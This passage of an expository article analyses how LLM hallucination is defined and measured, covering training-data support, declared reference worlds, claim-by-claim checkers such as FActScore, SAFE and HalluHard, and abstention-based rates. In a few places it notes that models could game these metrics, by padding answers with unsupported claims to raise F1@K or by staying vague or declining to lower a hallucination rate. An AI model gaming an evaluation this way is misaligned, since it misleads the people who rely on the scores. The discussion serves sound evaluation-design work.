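c is supported by D if, for some part d of D, d ⊨ c

This prevents the absurd conclusion about the Moon as long as each part is consistent. The rule does not specify how large a part may be. If a part is a single document, a correct inference from two documents has no support. If a part can be any collection of documents, the evaluator has to exclude collections that contradict themselves.

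The more serious problem is that the rule can support both an answer and its denial. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of biographies that are identical except for one detail. Suppose that one biography says Niels Cavalli studies at one university, and the other names a different one. If he attends only one university, then for the claim c that he attends the first:

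d₁ ⊨ c and d₂ ⊨ ¬c

A model could name the first university to one user and the second to another without hallucinating either time, because each claim has support. It could even name both in the same answer, and only the separate check for self-contradiction would reveal a problem.

Ravichander and colleagues mention a more troubling case, in which the training data include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims from conspiracy websites that he was born in Kenya. Under the HalluLens rule, the answer "Kenya" would not count as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues accept such results. They exempt controversial statements from being counted as hallucinations if the training data contain evidence for them, and they regard falsehoods learned from the data as a problem of factuality.

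A stricter rule could also require that no part of the data contradict the claim, but then a single conspiracy website would make "Hawaii" count as a hallucination. To accept "Hawaii" and reject "Kenya", the evaluator has to decide which websites to trust. HalluLens used training data as its reference source partly to avoid such decisions.

### Facts about the world

People who ask a factual question usually want to know what is true, whatever the training data contain. This is the main argument for checking answers against the world, as Zhang and colleagues do with their category of fact-conflicting hallucination. Except in a few cases, such as counting letters, an evaluator needs some record of the facts to do this.

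Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that established knowledge has no single definition and that truth can be plural. They choose one "source of truth" for each task, such as the official index of Python packages, and leave out tasks that ask for opinions. This works well for packages, which are either in the index or not. It works less well for the political essay in van Deemter's article, where choosing the source may decide the dispute.

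Records also go out of date. The TruthfulQA benchmark includes the reference answer that recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries. As Bang and colleagues point out, Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the benchmark appeared, though it later reversed course. For a time, the benchmark would have marked a correct, up-to-date answer as wrong.

Other reference answers are open to dispute. One says there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, but some studies dispute this. When Bang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-405B on TruthfulQA, they found more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the total, on which the model lost points although its answer could have been correct. Not all of these were due to bad reference answers, because the multiple-choice scoring method also favours options whose tone matches the model's usual writing.

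### A declared reference world

Liu and colleagues, who gave the example about Sherlock Holmes's address, want evaluators to state what they are checking against. Their definition has four main components:

- The *reference world* W = (S, H, R) represents what is true for the task. S is a set of possible states of the world, H is a set of possible histories (such as instructions and earlier dialogue), and R is a set of rules that determine which combinations are allowed.
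- The *view* V(W, x) is the part of that world relevant to an input x. In their examples, it is the information that the model can see.
- The *conflict policy* P determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The *truth function* T assigns each claim c a value of true, false or unknown, given W, P and x.

Let C(y) be the set of claims in an output y. Then y contains a hallucination if and only if

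for some c in C(y), T(x, c) = false

Suppose a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami. W consists of the relevant facts, including the official Nobel records, and P gives these facts priority over the model's memory. V is empty because the model has no documents to consult. Jon Fosse won, so the claim is false and the answer contains a hallucination. It would still contain one if the model correctly added that Murakami's novels deal with alienation.

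Liu and colleagues argue that earlier definitions are special cases of theirs, with different choices of W, V and P. Their argument is convincing for contradictions. If W is a news article, a summary that contradicts it makes a false claim.

Extrinsic hallucinations are harder to fit into the new definition. Maynez and colleagues counted the unsupported date in the summary about London's mayoral race as a hallucination, but it would not count under the new definition because its truth value is unknown.

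In their summarisation example, Liu and colleagues include a rule that the source article describes the events completely. Read strictly, this rule makes anything missing from the article false (database researchers call this a closed-world assumption), so the definition covers extrinsic hallucinations. But if the restaurant data are complete in the same sense, "x is a vegetarian restaurant" contradicts them, and the distinction between van Deemter's classes 3a and 3b is lost. "x is not a vegetarian restaurant" also becomes true, so a system could add it without hallucinating. The definition therefore either leaves out extrinsic hallucinations or treats missing information as false.

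HalluLens does not fit well either. To reproduce its rule that support from any part of the training data is enough, T would have to assign "true" to both a claim and its denial when the data supports both, but they cannot both be true in the same state of the world.

The formula also doesn't fully match the idea behind it. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world, and they want to exclude cases in which a model is internally uncertain but has learned to sound confident. The formula uses only the claims in the output, so it counts false claims of this kind the same as those that come from inaccurate modelling. To separate the two, an evaluator would need evidence about the model's internal state.

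Liu and colleagues concede that open-domain questions do not come with a complete W. They recommend using a limited source with a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines, and say the evaluation then measures consistency with that source instead of absolute truth. This amounts to faithfulness to a source the evaluator has chosen. They also admit that the choice of conflict policy may be subjective.

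The definition is probably more useful as a checklist than as a way to unify other definitions. If researchers had been required to state W, which is what an answer is checked against, Schmidtová and colleagues could have identified all the reference sources in their survey.

### Artificial worlds and conflicting sources

W can be complete if researchers build the world themselves. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this with simple grid maps, chess positions and records of commands on a Linux computer. Because the software tracks every object, chess piece or file, people do not need to label hallucinations.

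According to results reported in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made errors on 0.4% of grid-world questions about things it could directly observe. Its error rate was 25.3% on questions about cause and effect, such as which tiles would remain passable in a flood.

Some grid worlds contain signs that contradict what the model has observed. Under the conflict policy, the model's own observations take priority, but even strong models partly relied on the signs. In one world, objects drifted down a river, and models gave positions from an outdated notice board instead of working out how far the objects had moved. On one level, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated more with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than with none (28.4%). Too much trust in written text does not explain that increase, so the text may have distracted the model.

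The effect was similar but smaller in chess. When the researchers added incorrect text notation for the position below a correct picture of the board, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%.

HalluWorld also has questions for which the right answer is "cannot determine". In the Linux tasks, GPT-5.5 and o3 each failed 23.1% of these, usually a far higher rate than for other kinds of question. The benchmark counts a definite answer as a hallucination, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition. W includes the whole file system, so a model that guesses that a file exists may be right. The guess still counts as a hallucination because the visible text does not entail it, so the benchmark in effect checks these answers against V instead of W.

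If a definite answer counts as containing a hallucination because it falsely implies that the evidence is sufficient, then almost any confident assertion without support also contains one, including many that Liu and colleagues class as unknown.

Real documents conflict in more varied ways. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, distinguish six types of conflict: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. They tested seven language models on 5,781 examples and found that current models still fall short in resolving them.

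No simple policy would suit all six kinds of conflict. When sources disagree because the facts have changed over time, the newer one should usually be preferred, but a newer source can also contain misinformation. If one source gives the location of an event as France and another gives it as Paris, both can be true. When two sources express different perspectives, a good answer may have to report both.

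Reporting who says what also helps with the logical problem. If source a asserts P and source b asserts ¬P, the evaluator can put two statements in the reference world:

a says that P; b says that ¬P

The claims "a says P" and "b says ¬P" are consistent, even though P and ¬P are not. An evaluator can therefore check an answer that says "a and b disagree about P" without deciding who is right. Attribution does not help with an answer that asserts P itself. It can also make an essay misleading if the writer presents a fringe opinion and a scientific consensus as equal sides.

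### Sources the model cites

If an answer names its sources, the evaluator can check the answer against them by confirming that each source exists and supports the claim it is cited for. This requires neither access to the training data nor a complete record of the world, and ordinary readers can do it too.

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether cited sources exist. They asked older models for scientific references to support false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus, and searched for the titles in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of the prompts, and on average about a third of the titles in those responses were not in the index. Llama-3-70B supplied them for 73% of the prompts, and more than half of its titles were missing. They did not check whether the papers they found supported the claims.

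A claim that passes both checks may still be false. The model chooses its own premise, so it could cite a discredited article that says chloroquine cures coronavirus. The answer would be faithful to its source, and the evaluator would need another source to find the error.

### Two answers compared

These approaches disagree most clearly when applied to the same answers, as the table does with two examples from HalluLens. In the first, the model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked after the Paris Games which Summer Olympics was the latest, and it names Tokyo. In the second, a model says that Storyhouse, the non-existent bookstore in Hong Kong, has a unique collection of novels.

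| Reference source | "The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo" | "Storyhouse has a unique collection of novels" |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, under the HalluLens rule | not a hallucination, because the data support it | hallucination, because nothing in the data supports it |
| Facts about the world | false | false, or neither true nor false |
| Declared world that is current and lists every bookstore | false, so a hallucination | false, so a hallucination |
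| Declared world consisting of Wikipedia in September 2023 | true, so not a hallucination | unknown, so not a hallucination |
| Sources the model cites | supported if the model cites a page from before the Paris Games that says so | unsupported, unless a cited page describes such a shop |

The HalluLens verdict on Tokyo is debatable. By September 2023, many web pages listed Paris as the host of the 2024 Games. If the model has information that those Games are over, its training data support Paris better than Tokyo. The verdict is more convincing if the model has no information about the current date, because "latest" can then only mean the latest Games in its training data.

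The verdicts on Storyhouse depend on how one treats "unknown". HalluLens counts the detail about the novels as a hallucination because the model made it up. The detail is a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition only if it is false in the reference world.

Their example of Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, shows how awkward this can be. A model outputs two claims, that the capital is Freedstadt and that the population is two million. In the reference world, Freedonia has no capital, so the first claim is false and counts as a hallucination. Its population is unspecified, so the second claim is unknown and does not count. Both claims are made up, and most readers would object to them.

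But counting every unknown claim as a hallucination would bring back the false alarms that Valjakka and colleagues found. A better rule would consider how much the source covers. Suppose a claim has a probability p of being true before the evaluator looks it up. Suppose also that the source would mention it with probability r if it were true, and never if it were false. If the source does not mention the claim, the probability that it is true becomes

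p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

For a claim that is as likely to be true as false, p is 0.5. If the claim is that a certain bookstore exists in Hong Kong, and the source is a directory that lists 95% of the bookstores there, the store's absence from the directory reduces the probability that it exists from 50% to about 5%. If the source is a short text that would mention only 5% of them, the store's absence reduces the probability only to about 49%.

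## Checking long answers claim by claim

Most long answers mix true statements with false ones, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative. Evaluators therefore split the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that someone can check alone, and test each one against evidence that they look up. This evidence takes the place of the missing input and makes an entailment test possible again. The procedure has five steps:

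1. *Extract.* A language model rewrites the answer as a list of atomic claims.
2. *Filter.* It discards whatever nobody could verify, such as opinions.
3. *Retrieve.* For each remaining claim, a program collects passages from a fixed set of documents or a search engine.
4. *Verify.* A model judges whether the passages support the claim.
5. *Score.* The result is the share of claims that have support.

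Suppose someone asks a model about Marie Curie, and it writes:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and Henri Becquerel. In 1911 she won a second one, also in Physics. Her life is an inspiration to us all.

The filter removes the last sentence, and the others yield six claims.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | supported |
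| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie | supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel | supported |
| Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911 | supported |
| Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Physics | not supported (it was in Chemistry) |

Five of the six claims have support, so the answer scores 83%. In general, let C(y) be the set of claims extracted from an answer y, and E(c) the evidence retrieved for a claim c:

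score(y) = (number of claims c in C(y) with E(c) ⊨ c) / (number of claims in C(y))

If there is a single source, splitting the text does not change the logic. As long as the claims together have the same content as the answer, an input I entails the answer exactly when it entails every claim:

I ⊨ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ if and only if I ⊨ c₁, …, and I ⊨ cₙ

The split also shows where the fault is, which Dušek and Kasner's check for hallucinations could not do.

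In open-ended evaluation, however, each claim has its own evidence. If an answer merges the lives of two people called John Smith, a page about one man may support half of the claims and a page about the other may support the rest. Every claim then passes, even though the answer describes no real person. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) mentions D-FActScore, a variant of the procedure for texts with such ambiguous names.

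### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023 and called it FActScore. They tested it on biographies and used Wikipedia as the evidence, which limited it to subjects that Wikipedia covers.

In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with web search in their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE works. A language model writes a search query for the claim, and a search service returns snippets from Google's results. The model uses these to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

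VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer published in the same year, extracts only verifiable claims. This matters much more for an answer that mixes facts with advice than for a biography. VeriScore and the two earlier methods are slow because they call language models many times for each answer. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore because VeriScore suits a wider range of subjects than the earlier methods. It uses a single model, trained on VeriScore's output, to extract and verify all the claims in one call. The model presumably learned some of VeriScore's mistakes too.

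### Lost context and lost hedges

"In 1911 she won a second one" can't be checked on its own with a search engine, because it doesn't specify who "she" is or what she won. The model that extracts the claims has to add both details.

Researchers disagree about how well language models extract claims from long answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and another 13 (3.2%) were accurate but needed the surrounding text to make sense. But in *MedScore* (2025), annotators judged 81.3% of the claims that FActScore's method extracted from medical answers to be wrong. That method also produced more claims than either of the other two compared.

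Neither sample is large, and the 81.3% comes from only three answers. Differences in the kind of text probably explain much of the gap. The 15 answers were about people, science and geography, and such answers consist mostly of plain facts, while medical advice contains many conditions. If extraction shortens "Take a second dose if the fever returns" to "Take a second dose", the advice becomes dangerous. The researchers also had different incentives. The first group was checking the extraction that its own experiments relied on, while the second was proposing a replacement for FActScore.

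An extracted claim can also be more certain than the answer. Suppose the answer about Curie had said that radiation probably caused her fatal illness, and the extracted claim is "Radiation caused Marie Curie's fatal illness". If the evidence supports only the cautious version, the claim will fail, and the answer will lose a point even though the evidence supports what it said.

Liu and colleagues want extraction to preserve such differences. They would evaluate a hedged statement only if it is specific enough to be falsified, such as "X is 70% likely to be true". Even a statement like this is hard to test on its own, because a claim that is 70% likely to be true will be false 30% of the time. An evaluator would need many such statements to check whether about 70% of the claims are true.

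Extraction can change the facts stated in an answer. In an example from *DecMetrics* (2025), the extracting model turns a statement into "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949". The answer's score is then misleadingly high, because the evaluator has checked a claim that was not in the answer.

### How the split changes the score

The six claims about Curie are not the only reasonable split. An evaluator could keep one claim per sentence:

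- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867.
- Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and Henri Becquerel.
- Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize, in Physics, in 1911.

Two of these three claims have support, so the score falls from 83% to 67%. A finer split could add four claims to the original six: that Curie won a Nobel Prize, that she won one in 1903, that she won one in Physics, and that her husband's name was Pierre. Nine of the ten claims would then have support, for a score of 90%, although the answer and its one error are the same in all three cases.

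For this reason, *DecMetrics* warns that scores depend on the number of claims. If two studies use different extraction methods, that alone may explain a difference of several points between their scores. Thomson and Reiter's rule of choosing the correction with the fewest errors would not solve this, because a score calculated as a share of claims also depends on how finely one splits the correct parts.

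The score also gives every claim the same weight, so getting the year of Curie's birth wrong lowers it as much as saying that she never won a Nobel Prize. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes an evaluation that accounts for each claim's importance, which would also require judging what matters to the reader.

### When a search finds no evidence

SAFE's model reads only snippets of pages. Fan and colleagues point out that the evidence for a technical claim may be in a table, footnote or section that the snippet leaves out. In one of their examples, an answer cited a review article on leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, for the claim that some of them would contribute to a certain rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the article only in general terms, but a program that opened the article found the supporting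 passage. Ambiguously worded snippets can also make a false claim look true.

Reading whole pages reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a search returns only a sample of the available evidence. Let K be all the evidence that exists about a claim c, and E the part the search retrieves. In classical logic, adding premises never cancels an entailment, so if E ⊨ c then K ⊨ c. But K may entail c when E does not, because the relevant page is not in E.

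In data-to-text generation the evaluator has the whole input, so E and K are the same. If the restaurant data do not entail "vegetarian", no further search could show that they do, and the text is unfaithful to them. "No evidence found" after five web searches is a much weaker result. (Support is not final either, since K may contain other pages that contradict the claim.)

The formula at the end of the previous section shows how much weaker. Let p now be the share of a model's claims that are true, and r the probability that the search finds support for a true claim. If the search never finds support for a false claim, the formula gives the share of unsupported claims that are true. For a fixed r, this share rises as models improve, so more of their apparent errors are failures of the search. If r is 0.8, about 32% of unsupported claims are true for a model with 70% true claims, 64% for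 one with 90%, and 91% for one with 98%.

For well-documented subjects, r is probably close to 1. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, the set of questions published with SAFE. If that test counted unsupported claims as errors, its search must have rarely missed evidence for a true claim. We have less reason to think r is that high for an obscure court case.

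Many evaluators also don't separate contradicted claims from claims that only lack evidence. *VeriFastScore* reports that FActScore and SAFE label each claim either supported or unsupported. The claim that Curie's second Nobel Prize was in Physics, which any biography contradicts, therefore gets the same label as a true claim for which the search found no evidence. A third label for contradicted claims would keep van Deemter's distinction between classes 3a and 3b and show readers which failed claims are probably false.

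### Opinions and advice

Nobody can check a claim like "Her life is an inspiration to us all", and Liu and colleagues would call it unknown, not a hallucination. It is easy to remove because the opinion takes up the whole sentence. But opinions and facts often share a sentence, as in "Curie's death at 66 robbed France of its greatest scientist". A strict filter may discard her age at death along with the praise, while a loose one may leave the evaluator looking for evidence that she was France's greatest scientist.

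*MedScore* gives some idea of how much filters can remove. One of its datasets consists of doctors' replies to patients' questions, rewritten in the style of a chatbot. *MedScore* assumes that each reply contains at least one valid claim, but between 0% and 15% of the replies yielded no claims, depending on the extraction method. In a second dataset, PUMA, up to 54% of the answers yielded none.

An answer with no claims has no score, because computing one would mean dividing by zero. If the evaluator leaves such answers out, the average covers only answers that make claims. If the evaluator gives them full marks, a model can score well by being vague.

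### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026, partly because they thought existing tests had become too easy. To help find evidence, they ask the model in each question to cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program then tries to find and read that source.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on scientific research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court may hear a witness who says that the accused had planned to be 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the first two answers, a second language model generates the user's follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns.

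In the legal, research and medical domains, the judge extracts each claim that has a citation and checks whether the source exists and matches the details given, and whether it supports the claim. For example, one model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it states that reference answers should not change over time, so the claim passes the first check but fails the second.

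The judge searches up to five times for each claim, stops early if it has enough evidence, and can open web pages and PDF files. If it still can't decide, it passes the claim to a language model that searches the web by itself. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so Fan and colleagues look for invented packages, installation commands and functions instead. One of their examples is `pandas.read_jsonl`, which sounds plausible but does not exist in the pandas library. They judge each answer as a whole, because a function that looks invented when someone searches for it alone may be defined a few lines earlier in the answer.

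To limit costs, the evaluation used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three cited domains and checked up to five claims per answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per domain. In programming, it used all 200 opening questions. The table shows the hallucination rates for two of the models.

| Domain | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
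|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the 17 configurations tested, and GPT-5-nano had the highest, at 85.1%. Web search helped most on research and medical questions, but it slightly raised GPT's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming. The averages combine two different measures, because the programming figures are the share of answers with at least one error and the others are the share of claims that were hallucinated. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

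### What a failed citation means

HalluHard measures whether claims are faithful to the sources they cite, so the 60.0% is not the share of Claude's statements that were false. A true claim fails if the model attributes it to the wrong paper or if the paper supports only part of it. Without web search, a model has to cite from memory, which is hard even for people who know a subject well. The 60.0% is higher than the 1% on LongFact partly because HalluHard's questions are harder and partly because its criterion is stricter.

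The criterion also differs from the benchmark's own definition of hallucination. Like Bang and colleagues, who check answers against training data, Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output that neither the model's knowledge nor the documents it is given support. Under this definition, a model that states a true fact it has learned but cannot identify its source is not hallucinating, yet it fails the test.

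Other rules favour the models. The judge skips expressions of uncertainty and claims without citations, and it does not count a claim as a hallucination if a technical problem stops it from opening the source. A cautious model can also lower its hallucination rate by making only safe claims. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims from each answer reduces this advantage, but five claims from a short, safe answer will still score better than five from a long answer that takes more risks. Some benchmarks therefore also measure recall, to check whether the answer contains enough information.

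For research questions, Fan and colleagues report source failures and content failures separately. Under the judge's instructions, a claim with a bad source also fails on content, so subtracting source failures from content failures gives roughly the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

| Model, research questions | Source fails | Content fails | Genuine source, unsupported content |
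|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |

With web search, both models cited far fewer papers that don't exist or don't match the citation. But GPT attributed unsupported content to genuine sources as often as before, while Claude did so about half as often. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. GPT more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopaedias, which are easier to read. If so, part of Claude's advantage comes from choosing sources it could read, which is sensible but doesn't show that it reads papers more accurately.

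More reasoning did not reliably help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues note that models write longer answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Longer answers would explain a higher number of errors, but not a higher share of claims that are wrong, unless the additional claims are less reliable than the rest.

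### How far the judge agrees with people

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours extracting and checking the claims in ten answers to research questions. The table compares their agreed labels with those of three automatic judges on just over 120 claims.

| Comparison | Agreement on the source | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
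| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge agreed with the students on content for about seven more claims than SAFE did. In half of the cases that SAFE got wrong and HalluHard's judge got right, SAFE had access to too little of the source. This fits the argument for reading full texts, though the sample is too small to estimate how much it helps. A separate check of 100 legal claims found similar agreement, 94% on the source and 86% on the content.

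Extraction caused few problems here. Of the 128 claims the program extracted, only one should have been left out, and seven were valid claims that one or both students had overlooked.

Most of the remaining disagreements were about how strict to be. The judge rejected one citation because it gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It rejected another claim because the answer had added sample questions for physics students to the psychologist Carol Dweck's advice, and her book did not contain them. The OpenAI model accepted the questions as illustrations. The students also disagreed with each other about strictness. One wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source, and the other accepted a paraphrase. The full text does not settle which claims it supports, just as the complete restaurant data did not settle whether x was affordable.

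### Later turns

In the legal, research and medical domains, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues think this is because models take their own earlier answers as input and build on the mistakes in them. As evidence, they counted how many of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared in later turns. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

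By these counts, some errors persist, but the share was below 10% for most models, so repeated references probably don't explain the whole rise. The questions in the legal conversations also changed. The first was broad, but the model playing the user was then instructed to ask something specific about precedents, cases or principles, which may be harder to answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* examines a related decline within single long answers and attributes it mainly to "facts exhaustion", meaning that a model runs out of knowledge about the subject, rather than to errors that spread. The same could happen over three turns on one subject. One could separate these explanations by correcting the first answer before asking the next question and checking whether the error rate still rises.

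In programming, the rate fell with each turn. Fan and colleagues observe that these conversations begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which leaves less room for invention. The scoring method may also contribute, because a single invented function fails the whole answer. An answer with less code is therefore less likely to fail, even if the model is no more reliable line by line.

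## Omission, informativeness and declining to answer

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a model replies only that she was born in Warsaw. The answer scores 100% when an evaluator checks it claim by claim, although it leaves out nearly everything the user wanted to know. Liu and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, because it contains no false claim.

In data-to-text generation, the second half of the entailment test (O ⊨ I) detects omissions. The question about Curie comes with no input data to serve as I. The evaluator can't use everything that is true of her either, since no answer could entail all of it and few readers would want one that did. The test needs a list of what a complete answer contains, and for most questions nobody has written one. Van Deemter suggests asking whether the output is informative enough, but this doesn't specify what to measure informativeness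 against.

### Counting supported claims

One substitute for the list is a number. Wei, Yang and colleagues, who developed the search-based evaluator SAFE, have the evaluator choose K, the number of supported claims that a reader would want. If an answer contains n claims and S of them have support, then

precision = S / n

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

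An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The table compares an answer with 24 supported claims out of 30 to a longer one with 40 out of 60.

| Answer | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1@16 | F1@32 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 supported | 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 40 of 60 supported | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The longer answer scores higher than the shorter one with K = 32, despite having more than three times as many unsupported claims, but lower with K = 16. The two answers tie at K = 30, and an evaluator cannot tell from a question about Marie Curie whether 30 is too many or too few.

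The measure can also reward padding. As long as S does not exceed K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (n + K)

Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S / (n + K), half the current score. For the shorter answer with K = 32, that is 24/62, or 39%. A model trained to maximise F1@K could therefore learn to add claims that are more likely to be unsupported than supported.

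Recall at K depends even more than precision on how the evaluator splits the text. In the previous section, three ways of splitting the same answer about Curie, which contains one mistake, gave 2 supported claims out of 3, 5 out of 6 and 9 out of 10. With K = 10, the F1 scores are 0.31, 0.63 and 0.90.

Recall at K also depends only on how many supported claims the answer contains, not which ones. An answer with 32 supported claims about Curie's schools and addresses would get full recall at K = 32 even if it never mentioned radioactivity.

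### Lists of required facts

The obvious remedy is to write the missing list. Suppose an expert decides that a good answer to a question must convey the facts f₁ to fₘ. An evaluator can then test for omissions much as Dušek and Kasner did with restaurant data, by checking each fact against the output:

O ⊨ f₁, …, O ⊨ fₘ

Several current benchmarks work roughly like this, though their criteria need not all be facts. GDP.pdf, by the data company Surge AI, tests whether models can answer questions about professional documents. It has 100 PDF files totaling 4,592 pages, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, with full credit on 33.2% of tasks.

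That figure is less bad than it sounds, because a response must meet every criterion to pass. On a task with 13 criteria, a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only about a third of the time. The all-or-nothing rule suits tasks where any omission is serious, such as listing the exclusions in an insurance policy. For an encyclopaedic answer, the share of criteria met would be more informative.

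GDP.pdf supplies the documents, so it does not test open-ended generation. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health with criteria written by physicians, comes closer. Artificial Analysis lists both tests in a catalogue it publishes with its own benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The catalogue also lists a legal test whose scoring resembles the two-way entailment check. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria and check it against the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

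Such a list specifies what an answer must include, as the input did in data-to-text generation, but unlike the input, it doesn't limit what else the answer may claim. An evaluator who also wants to find false claims therefore needs a second reference source.

The lists are also expensive and exist only for questions someone chose in advance. Two physicians might write different lists for the same patient.

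### Three denominators

F1@K gives "I don't know" a score of 0, the same as an answer with 20 invented claims and no true ones. The score doesn't reflect how differently these answers affect readers, who may believe the invented claims but can look elsewhere after reading "I don't know".

Benchmarks with short questions therefore often count abstentions separately, which makes the phrase "hallucination rate" ambiguous. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16.

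| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| questions attempted | 24 / (60 + 24) | 29% |
| questions not answered correctly | 24 / (24 + 16) | 60% |

Users receive a wrong answer to 24% of their questions, and 29% of the answers the model gives are wrong. When the model lacks the right answer, it guesses wrongly 60% of the time rather than declining.

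Artificial Analysis uses the last of these denominators. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the firm's benchmark, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Another language model then grades each answer. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers, then

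accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. In van Deemter's terms, "25" is too weak, because it is true but leaves out the required decimal place. A partially correct answer counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not the numerator, so a model can lower its rate by giving vague answers as well as by declining to answer.

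Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol on the current version of the benchmark. In October the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. None of these rates is the share of a model's answers that are false.

We can convert some of them because Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. It was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply the following approximate results.

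| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |

The rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but Opus is better if the harm is less than about half that, perhaps because the user will check the answer anyway.

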